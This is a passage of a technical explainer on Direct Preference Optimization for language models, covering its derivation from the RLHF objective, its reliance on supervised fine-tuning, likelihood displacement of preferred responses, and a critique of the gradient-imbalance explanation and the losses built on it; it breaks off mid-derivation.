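# Direct Preference Optimization: Its Dependence on Supervised Fine-Tuning and the Falling Likelihood of Preferred Responses

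## How DPO works and what was observed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response is better. The 2023 paper *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both steps with ordinary gradient descent on a single loss function. The method spread quickly. Meta used it for Llama 3, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its Tulu models.

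Within a year, some researchers had found that DPO does poorly when it starts from a weak model. Others had noticed that it often makes the preferred responses *less* likely, which seems like the opposite of what it should do. The structure of the loss explains how this can happen even as the loss falls during training.

### Probabilities, supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

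$$\pi(y|x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\,|\,x,\,y_{<k}).$$

Such products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, which is −69.3 in this example. On a training curve, a fall of 10 in log-probability means that a 100-token response has become about 22,000 times less likely, but if the fall is spread evenly across the tokens, each token loses only about a tenth of its probability.

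Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses by raising their log-probability, using the loss $-\log\pi(y|x)$. A pretrained model continues text of every sort and may well follow a question with more questions, so SFT teaches it to answer. The SFT responses can come from an unrelated dataset or, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Unintentional Unalignment*, from the preferred responses in the preference data.

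SFT has no notion of a worse answer. A preference pair adds one by combining a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$, as judged by a human or another AI system. The pair is on-policy if both responses were sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they came from somewhere else, such as a fixed dataset that other models wrote. Running SFT on the preferred responses alone is a poor substitute for using the pair. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports experiments in which this raised the log-probability of *both* responses, presumably because two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common.

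### From a reward to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective of RLHF. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number for how good response $y$ is, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen reference model. For each prompt, the aim is a model $\pi$ (a "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

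The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back into the objective confirms that it is optimal. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where only the second term depends on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses. However, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model.

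DPO gets around this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The link to the data is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is $\beta$ times the quantity

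$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)},$$

with the trained model $\pi_\theta$ now standing in for the unknown optimum. Each of the two terms is a log-ratio, the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference, and their difference $m$ is the margin. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

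$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big].$$

Many papers plot $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response and call it the "implicit reward". When training starts from the reference model, a negative implicit reward means that the response is now less likely than it was at the start of training.

The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)\Big].$$

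Descending this gradient pushes up on the log-probability of $y^+$ and down on that of $y^-$, with the same weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ on both. The weight is $\beta/2$ at a margin of zero and shrinks slowly as the margin grows. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range for $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.05 and doesn't drop to 0.009 until the margin reaches about 23, when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's has grown by a factor of about ten billion.

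DPO can lower $\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)$ even though its gradient includes a term that pushes it up. That term and the one that pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)$ down act on the same parameters, and the second can reduce $\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)$ by more than the first increases it.

### Why the SFT model serves twice

DPO usually uses the SFT model as both the starting point for training and the frozen reference. These roles are separate, and the algebra does not require the same model for both.

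DPO has to start from a model that already answers prompts, because it only adjusts the relative odds of whole responses. It does not directly teach the model to write fluent English or to stop at the end of an answer, so the model must already do both. The reference has to be a model worth staying close to, because the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses. The KL penalty in the original objective guards against the policy drifting toward responses unlike any that were judged. The SFT model meets both requirements, and using it as both starting point and reference means that every log-ratio and every margin begins at exactly zero.

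If no suitable SFT model exists, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends making one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. This keeps the reference model close to the kind of text in the pairs. It also means that DPO starts from a model just trained to make those responses likely, which matters for interpreting a later fall in their likelihood.

### The loss depends only on the margin

The model's probabilities enter the DPO loss only through $m$, so policies with different probabilities can have the same loss. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference model gives probability 0.4 to the preferred response, 0.4 to the dispreferred response and 0.2 to a third response that appears in no pair. The table compares three policies, with $\beta=0.1$.

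| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, dispreferred | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −1.39 | −3.69 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.22 | −0.29 | 0.51 | 0.668 |
| Policy C | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.81 | −1.49 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

Policy B makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as most people would expect of preference training. Policy A makes the preferred response four times less likely, but its loss is lower than policy B's because it makes the dispreferred response forty times less likely, giving a margin of $\ln 10=2.30$. Policy C has the same margin and therefore the same loss as policy A, although it makes the preferred response nine times as likely as policy A does.

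In policy A, the probability taken from the pair goes to the third response. Whether that is bad depends on whether the third response is better than both responses in the pair or is, say, gibberish, but the loss on this pair is the same either way. The objective at the start of the derivation penalizes KL divergence from the reference, which is about 1.15 for policy A and 0.03 for policy B, so A would need much more reward to score as well. That penalty covers all three responses, while the loss on this pair involves only two.

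The algebra therefore allows the preferred response's likelihood to fall but does not require it, since policy C would give an equally low loss. Which of these policies gradient descent reaches is an empirical question.

### The first reports

Credit for the first report usually goes to a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, cite it for what they already call a well-observed phenomenon, and Razin and colleagues list it first among earlier observations. But it is somewhat unclear who reported it first. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) also worked on the problem in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, which first appeared in February 2024, and blamed the exclusive focus on relative likelihood. Their October revision, however, cites other papers for the observation.

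By April 2024 several groups had published training curves. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from reasoning tasks, once with DPO and once with each of two other losses. Under all three losses, the implicit reward of the dispreferred responses fell and the gap between the rewards of preferred and dispreferred responses widened. The implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero only under DPO. The same group's DPO run on a 70-billion-parameter model failed, with rewards heading toward minus infinity.

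Rafailov and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the original DPO paper, saw the likelihood of preferred responses fall on a milder task. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When SFT came before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the reward for preferred responses stayed above zero.

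The most useful of these early reports, to my reader's purposes at least, may be the one with a counterexample.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* tracks the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses on held-out data in two settings. With Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark set of instructions, both fell. With the larger Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset that pairs responses from models of differing ability, the log-probability of the preferred response rose and that of the dispreferred one fell, as in policy B. The settings differ in both model size and data, so the comparison cannot show which caused the different results, but it does show that DPO does not always make preferred responses less likely. In the same paper's toy problem, which uses ten-token responses and a loss closely related to DPO's, preferred responses became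 more likely with few prompts and less likely with many.

These were small models by present standards, but the observation has held up. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven papers for it, the latest from 2025, and describes the theory behind it as still partial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a known failure mode called "likelihood collapse". Proposed causes include a lopsided gradient, preferred and rejected responses that are too similar, a shift of probability towards the model's most likely output, and the DPO objective itself.

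### Likelihood displacement

The name that stuck comes from Razin and colleagues, who also gave the phenomenon a precise definition. Take a model before training, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{fin}}$, and suppose that training succeeded in the sense that the preference loss went down. Likelihood displacement occurred if the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ also went down:

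$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+|x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+|x).$$

Likelihood displacement occurs for a single pair if $\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)$ falls for that pair. Policy A is an example, since the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.585 while the probability of the preferred response drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

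The condition on the loss excludes runs in which training failed. Because the definition uses an average, if nine preferred responses gain 1 in log-probability and a tenth loses 20, the whole dataset counts as displaced even though nine of the ten became more likely. The definition is also weaker than some descriptions. Pipano and colleagues, for instance, describe both probabilities going to zero, whereas here any decline in the average is enough.

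Displacement is not necessarily harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, such as a paraphrase of it, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse, such as ones that mean the opposite.

### Two criticisms, not one

Feng and colleagues describe two complaints about DPO, that it is sensitive to how well SFT went and that it hinders the model from learning to produce preferred responses. These are separate claims, and different measurements are relevant to each, but they are easy to conflate because the paper explains both with one analysis of the gradient.

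To test whether DPO depends on SFT, one runs the same DPO training from different SFT models and compares the quality of the final models. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses happens within a single run, so a plot of their log-probabilities is enough to show it. The word "hinders" is ambiguous because a preferred response that gains probability too slowly fits the complaint of Feng and colleagues, but likelihood displacement requires an actual decline.

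DPO's dependence on SFT and the falling likelihood of preferred responses can each occur without the other. If a weak SFT model typically writes poor answers and gives a good one a probability of $10^{-30}$, DPO could raise that probability a hundredfold, with no displacement, and the model would still almost never write the good answer. With an excellent SFT model, DPO can shift probability from preferred responses to equally good paraphrases, and nobody reading the output would notice.

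In the Reddit experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, the likelihood of preferred responses fell when SFT came before DPO but did not fall when SFT was skipped. If poor SFT caused likelihood displacement, skipping SFT should have made the fall worse.

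## The view that DPO pushes harder on the dispreferred response

Feng and colleagues attribute both complaints to the DPO loss lowering the probability of the dispreferred response faster than it raises that of the preferred one, so that the model learns to avoid dispreferred responses without learning to produce preferred ones. Several later papers take this imbalance as established and design new losses to correct it. But the imbalance appears when one differentiates the loss with respect to probabilities and vanishes when one uses log-probabilities instead.

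### The loss as a function of two ratios

The analysis takes a single preference pair and describes the model by two numbers:

$$x_1=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)},\qquad x_2=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

These are the exponentials of the two log-ratios. At $x_1=2$, the preferred response is twice as likely as under the reference model. The margin is $m=\log(x_1/x_2)$, and the loss on the pair becomes

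$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}}.$$

Its partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1}=-\frac{\beta}{x_1}\cdot\frac{x_2^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2}=\frac{\beta}{x_2}\cdot\frac{x_2^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}}.$$

The partial derivative of the loss with respect to $x_1$ is always negative and the one with respect to $x_2$ is always positive, so a gradient descent step raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, as it should. In magnitude, the first is $x_2/x_1$ times the second.

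Feng and colleagues expect $x_1$ to rise above 1 during training and $x_2$ to fall below 1, making this ratio smaller than 1. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$, that the preferred response is as likely as it was at the start ($x_1=1$), and that the dispreferred response has become a hundred times less likely ($x_2=0.01$). Then $x_2^{\beta}=0.63$, and the derivatives of the loss are −0.039 with respect to $x_1$ and 3.87 with respect to $x_2$, so the loss is a hundred times steeper in $x_2$. On their reading, DPO at this point keeps lowering the likelihood of a dispreferred response that is already much less likely, and does almost nothing to raise the likelihood of the preferred one.

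### From the gradient field to the SFT model

To explain why DPO depends on SFT, Feng and colleagues plot the two derivatives as a field of arrows over a square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical. Each region of the square represents a kind of model. The derivatives in the table are calculated from their formulas at $\beta=0.1$, using 0.01 for small values and 1 for large ones.

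| Region | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Derivative in $x_1$ | Derivative in $x_2$ | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.01 | 1 | −6.13 | 0.06 | The model tends to write dispreferred responses; $x_1$ rises fast |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | The model can write both; little changes, and training may stall |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 3.87 | $x_2$ falls fast; $x_1$ barely changes |
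| Bottom left | 0.01 | 0.01 | −5.00 | 5.00 | The model can write neither; raising $x_1$ does not take priority |

On this view, SFT determines where in the square DPO begins. A model with poor SFT may start at the bottom left, because it gives a low probability to every decent response, whether preferred or dispreferred. Or it may start at the top right, where the arrows are short and training is slow. Either way, the model ends up poorly aligned because the probability of the preferred response grows slowly.

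### The same argument in plain probabilities

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give a similar account in *3D-Properties*, but differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves instead of their ratios to the reference. The derivative for the dispreferred response is then larger than the one for the preferred response by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y^+|x)/\pi_\theta(y^-|x)$. As the dispreferred response's probability goes to zero (with $\beta$ below 1), its derivative grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred response goes to zero.

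The title refers to three consequences they draw from this: a drastic drop in the likelihood of dispreferred responses, a degradation of training into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability onto responses that don't appear in any pair. The third covers likelihood displacement. They argue that once the push on the preferred response has faded, its likelihood falls along with that of the dispreferred response because the two share many tokens.

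They illustrate this with a toy model, a three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses are preferred, four are dispreferred, and two appear in no pair. When the first eight all started at a probability of 0.12, the preferred responses became more likely early in training and then declined, while the two unseen responses gained. To imitate off-policy data, they lowered some starting probabilities to 0.02. Training went best when the preferred and dispreferred responses both started at 0.12, with the best response peaking at about 0.6 and little probability shifting to the unseen ones. They attribute this to an on-policy dispreferred response having further to fall in probability before its derivative explodes.

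Later papers have repeated the argument. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the concavity of the logarithm to derive a similar dominance of the dispreferred response, and propose a loss that bounds its influence. *InfoPO* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the gradient on the model's parameters becomes extremely large as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero.

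### The imbalance disappears in log-probabilities

A derivative with respect to a probability gives the change in the loss per unit of probability. It does not give the distance that the probability will move, because nobody trains a language model by adjusting the probabilities of whole responses directly. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, and the chain rule supplies the missing factor. For the dispreferred response,

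$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y^-|x)=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}\cdot\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x).$$

The imbalance comes entirely from the probability in the denominator, which cancels. The same cancellation for the preferred response leaves the gradient from the previous section, with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ on both log-probabilities. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also gives the parameter gradient in this form, with one shared coefficient. In the example with derivatives of −0.039 and 3.87, the loss is a hundred times steeper in $x_2$, but the same small change in log-probability moves $x_2$ only a hundredth as far as $x_1$. Multiplying each derivative by its own ratio (1 and 0.01) therefore gives −0.039 and 0.039.

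In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) propose a method to correct the imbalance, but they grant that the gradients are balanced in log-probability. They argue that the problem is in probability space, where the two probabilities change at different rates. In their example, the preferred response has a probability of 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02, so the derivative for the preferred response is only a fifth as large. But a smaller derivative doesn't mean slower change. If equal pushes move the two log-probabilities by +0.1 and −0.1, the preferred response rises from 0.10 to 0.1105 and the dispreferred one falls from 0.02 to 0.0181, so the preferred response's probability changes by more than five times as much.

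Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out the change in each probability, which they point out Feng and colleagues never quantify. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the parameter gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta\pi_\theta(y^+|x)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),$$

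$$\Delta\pi_\theta(y^-|x)=-\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\,\big(\|g^-\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big).$$

The current probability multiplies the change instead of dividing it. All else being equal, the *more* likely response moves further.

This also rules out the exploding parameter gradient described in *InfoPO*, at least as a result of dividing by a tiny probability. A language model computes next-token probabilities by applying a softmax to a list of scores, called logits. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to those logits has length at most $\sqrt{2}$, however unlikely the token is. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues calculate the gradients token by token and find that those from the two responses are on the same scale. They concede that DPO may cause no numerical instability at a single token, but say, without a derivation, that the three properties still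 matter over a whole sequence.

Their comparison with reward models has a similar problem, because the two losses are equally balanced when both are differentiated with respect to rewards. The reward-model loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two rewards, which they take to show that reward-model training lacks DPO's flaw. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. But DPO has implicit rewards too, and the derivatives of its loss with respect to them are $-\sigma(-\beta m)$ and $+\sigma(-\beta m)$, which are also equal and opposite.

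### A slow rise is not a fall

Even if the derivatives in $x_1$ and $x_2$ described training accurately, they would not explain likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely. The derivative in $x_1$ is negative at every point of the square, so gradient descent in these two variables always makes the preferred response more likely, if sometimes slowly. This fits the complaint that DPO "hinders" learning.

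Feng and colleagues argue that $x_2/x_1$ is below 1 by assuming that the preferred response becomes more likely. The assumption is unnecessary, since $x_2/x_1$ equals $e^{-m}$, which is below 1 for any pair with a positive margin $m$. The ratio therefore contains no information beyond the margin and cannot distinguish policy A in the earlier table, where the preferred response becomes less likely, from policy C, where it becomes more likely.

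The likelihood of the preferred response can fall only if the two responses are coupled in some way. Ma and colleagues inadvertently show this. They call gradient imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations, but their first theorem gives each response its own logit and assumes that the gradients of different logits are nearly orthogonal. Under those assumptions, DPO raises the preferred response's logit by the same amount as it lowers the dispreferred response's logit. The other logits don't change, so the preferred response can only become more likely.

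The same reasoning applies to the toy model of Yan and colleagues. Each prompt there has one best response, which is preferred in every pair for that prompt. If the model were a lookup table with a separate score for every prompt and response, DPO would only raise the best response's score and lower its rivals' scores, so the best response's probability could not fall. It did fall in their experiment, so the cause must lie in the network weights that prompts and responses share.

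Feng and colleagues mention such a coupling informally, remarking that when the two responses are nearly the same text, the gradient on one partly counteracts the gradient on the other. Jian and colleagues express this interaction as the term $g^+\!\cdot g^-$, and the preferred response loses probability whenever that term exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. They tracked $\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-$ while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and the difference changed from positive to negative along with it. This interaction through shared parameters is a separate explanation of displacement, and it applies equally when the pushes on the two responses are equal.

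### Where DPO starts

The explanation of DPO's dependence on SFT has a more basic problem. Standard DPO starts from its own reference model, so every pair starts at $x_1=x_2=1$, with derivatives of $-\beta/2$ and $+\beta/2$, however good or bad the SFT model is. A better SFT model therefore can't give DPO a better starting region in these coordinates.

The regions come from how Feng and colleagues drew the figure. They explain in a footnote that they set both reference probabilities to 1, which turns the axes into plain probabilities and imitates a method with no reference model. They justify this by saying the constants only stretch or compress the picture. That's true of its shape, but stretching the axes also moves the starting point, and the argument about SFT concerns only the starting point.

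The top right corner of the picture is the point $x_1=x_2=1$, where every ordinary DPO run begins. They also warn of small gradients and hard-to-escape saddle points there, but the loss has no saddle points, since neither derivative is zero for any positive, finite $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Their two descriptions of the left-hand side also conflict. According to the first, $x_1$ increases rapidly when it is small and $x_2$ is large. According to the second, which supports the claim about SFT, a model that starts on the left cannot raise $x_1$ quickly because the gradient favours $x_2$. The formulas match the first description in the upper part of that side, where the derivative in $x_1$ is a hundred times the derivative in $x_2$. They match the second only in the part of the bottom left corner where $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$.

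The paper reports no experiments and leaves them to future work. In *SGDPO*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later ran DPO on the same preference data starting from four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B, and got very different reward curves. This shows that the starting model affects DPO training, which looks like support for the earlier paper, but the gradient field can't explain why the curves differ because all four runs start at $x_1=x_2=1$.

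### What survives

The SFT model does enter the analysis if plain probabilities replace the ratios. At the start of training, the two derivatives become $-\beta/2$ and $+\beta/2$ divided by the probabilities that the SFT model assigns to the two responses, so their starting values depend on the SFT model. The effect on learning is clearer in the formulas of Jian and colleagues, in which each probability changes in proportion to its current value. A gain of 5 in log-probability takes a response from a probability of 0.001 to 0.15, at which the model will write it regularly. If a weak SFT model gives good responses tiny probabilities, their log-probabilities must rise much more before its output changes noticeably.

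SFT has the same long climb, because it also works by raising log-probabilities. But the SFT loss keeps a weight of 1 on the response throughout, while DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, and the margin can grow solely because the dispreferred response becomes less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, if the dispreferred response's log-probability falls by 23 and the preferred response's stays the same, training on the pair has largely stopped, and the preferred response is no likelier than before. This is a sound version of the "degradation into response suppression" that Yan and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require the two pushes to be unequal.

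Equal pushes can also change the two responses' log-probabilities by different amounts. Dividing each formula of Jian and colleagues by the response's current probability gives the change in its log-probability. The fall of the dispreferred response then exceeds the rise of the preferred one by an amount proportional to $\|g^-\|^2-\|g^+\|^2$. If the model is already confident of nearly every token in the preferred response, $g^+$ is small and the log-probability has little room to rise, while an unlikely dispreferred response can have a much larger gradient. So the dispreferred response may well move faster, but this depends on the model and the two texts, and with other texts the preferred response could move faster.

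### Yan and colleagues' runs on language models

The most informative data on this come from Yan and colleagues, who trained two Chinese-English models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on mathematics problems. For on-policy pairs, they sampled eight answers per problem from the 33B model and had GPT-4 pick the best and worst. They reused these answers for the 13B model, so its pairs are only approximately on-policy. For off-policy pairs, the preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions and the dispreferred ones came from a 7B Qwen model. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token over training, followed by the share of test answers that earned full marks from GPT-4. Before DPO, the shares were 32.2% for the 13B model and 44.5% for the 33B model.

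| Preferred from | Dispreferred from | 13B, preferred | 13B, dispreferred | 13B, full marks | 33B, preferred | 33B, dispreferred | 33B, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
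| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

In seven of the eight runs, the dispreferred response's log-probability changed more than the preferred response's, so the first of the three properties is reasonably accurate as a description.

The theory explains displacement poorly. The preferred response became less likely only in the fully on-policy runs, where the dispreferred response fell least. When the 33B model trained against Qwen's answers, the dispreferred responses lost 0.313 per token, the steepest drop in the table, yet the preferred ones became slightly more likely. If a collapse of the dispreferred response dragged the preferred one down, the preferred response should have fallen in the runs where the dispreferred response fell most. The runs with displacement also scored best for both models, which counts against treating a falling preferred likelihood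 as a sign of failure.

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of on-policy training to the slow decline in the probability of dispreferred responses. That fits the first row of the table but not the others. Among the remaining 13B runs, the faster the decline, the better the score. They also plot the two derivatives during training and find that the one for the dispreferred response is far larger and grows faster. But the ratio of the derivatives equals the inverse ratio of the probabilities by definition, so the plot confirms the calculus but does not test whether the imbalance matters.

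They then tried a remedy called Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller $\beta$ on the dispreferred log-ratio than on the preferred one. On the 33B model, with $\beta$ set to 0.08 for the dispreferred term and 0.1 for the preferred term, the share of full marks rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on one mathematics test and from 80.2% to 81.2% on another. The first test has 2,000 problems, so its gain amounts to four answers. On a poetry task, lowering the dispreferred coefficient to about 0.08 improved results, but lowering it further made them worse.

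### Losses that rebalance the gradient

Several groups have built losses that counteract the supposed imbalance. Such a loss might improve DPO even if the theory behind it is wrong, because it pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response more than DPO does.

Zhu and colleagues add a term that compares each full response with a randomly chosen part of the other. A part of the dispreferred response has usually lost less probability than the whole, so the margin in this term stays smaller and the push on the preferred response lasts longer. They report relative gains over DPO of up to 9.19% across four models and eight benchmarks.

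Ma and colleagues reweight the two log-ratios directly. They observe that exact balance would need a coefficient on the preferred response proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities, which often makes the gradient too large for stable training, so they use logarithms of the probabilities instead. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, their Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from −0.69 under DPO to 0.78 and reduced the harm score, where lower is better, from −1.94 to −4.13. A cruder variant, which had earned the highest reward on a small synthetic problem, did slightly worse than DPO on both scores, and its validation loss sometimes jumped during training.

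AdaDPO is the closest to a direct test of the theory of Feng and colleagues, because it aims to equalise the derivatives pair by pair. It leaves $\beta$ on the dispreferred log-ratio and replaces it on the preferred one with

$$\beta_w=\beta\cdot\frac{x_1}{x_2},$$

which the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients. Substituting this into the derivatives makes them equal in size. Since $x_1/x_2=e^{m}$, the method pushes $e^{m}$ times harder on the preferred log-probability than on the dispreferred one. Chen and colleagues say openly that they are introducing an asymmetry in log-probability to get balance in probability.

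In their main experiments, they apply only a small part of this correction. Whole-response ratios made training unstable on long answers, so they average each log-ratio over the response's tokens before computing the coefficient, and cap the multiplier at 2. For two 100-token responses with a margin of 23, the averaged version multiplies $\beta$ by $e^{0.23}$, or about 1.26, while exact balance would require a factor of about ten billion.

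They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and with AdaDPO, trying 16 settings for each method (four learning rates and four values of $\beta$). GPT-4 Turbo judged the outputs on three benchmarks. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, gives both a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table shows the best result for each method.

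| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 28.5% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 7.58 |
| DPO | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.9% | 8.01 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3% | 46.1% | 41.5% | 8.03 |

AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings, which is decent evidence of a small gain on that measure for this model and dataset. It had the higher raw win rate in only 9. DPO scored slightly better on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals overlap. Chen and colleagues regard the difference on MT-Bench as too small to be meaningful. Most of the improvement over the SFT model comes from DPO itself.

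The size of the cap matters more than the choice between DPO and AdaDPO. At $\beta=0.01$, the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% with a cap of 2 and 40.5% with a cap of 2.5, a difference about twice AdaDPO's best-case advantage over DPO. The win rate fell further, to 38.4% with a cap of 5 and 34.9% with a cap of 10, even though a higher cap lets the coefficients get closer to exact balance. This suggests that the imbalance isn't what held DPO back. Chen and colleagues treat likelihood displacement as a separate problem and leave open whether AdaDPO reduces it.

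## The view that similar response pairs pull each other down

If every response had its own score, as in a lookup table, training on a pair could not make the preferred response less likely. The same is true of a model that writes one token at a time, if it stores a separate, freely adjustable list of logits for each context (the prompt plus the tokens written so far).

Take two one-token responses to a prompt $x$. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_y-\pi$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. A DPO step moves the logits in the direction

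$$(e_{y^+}-\pi)-(e_{y^-}-\pi)=e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}.$$

The probabilities cancel, so only the two tokens' own logits change, and the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to

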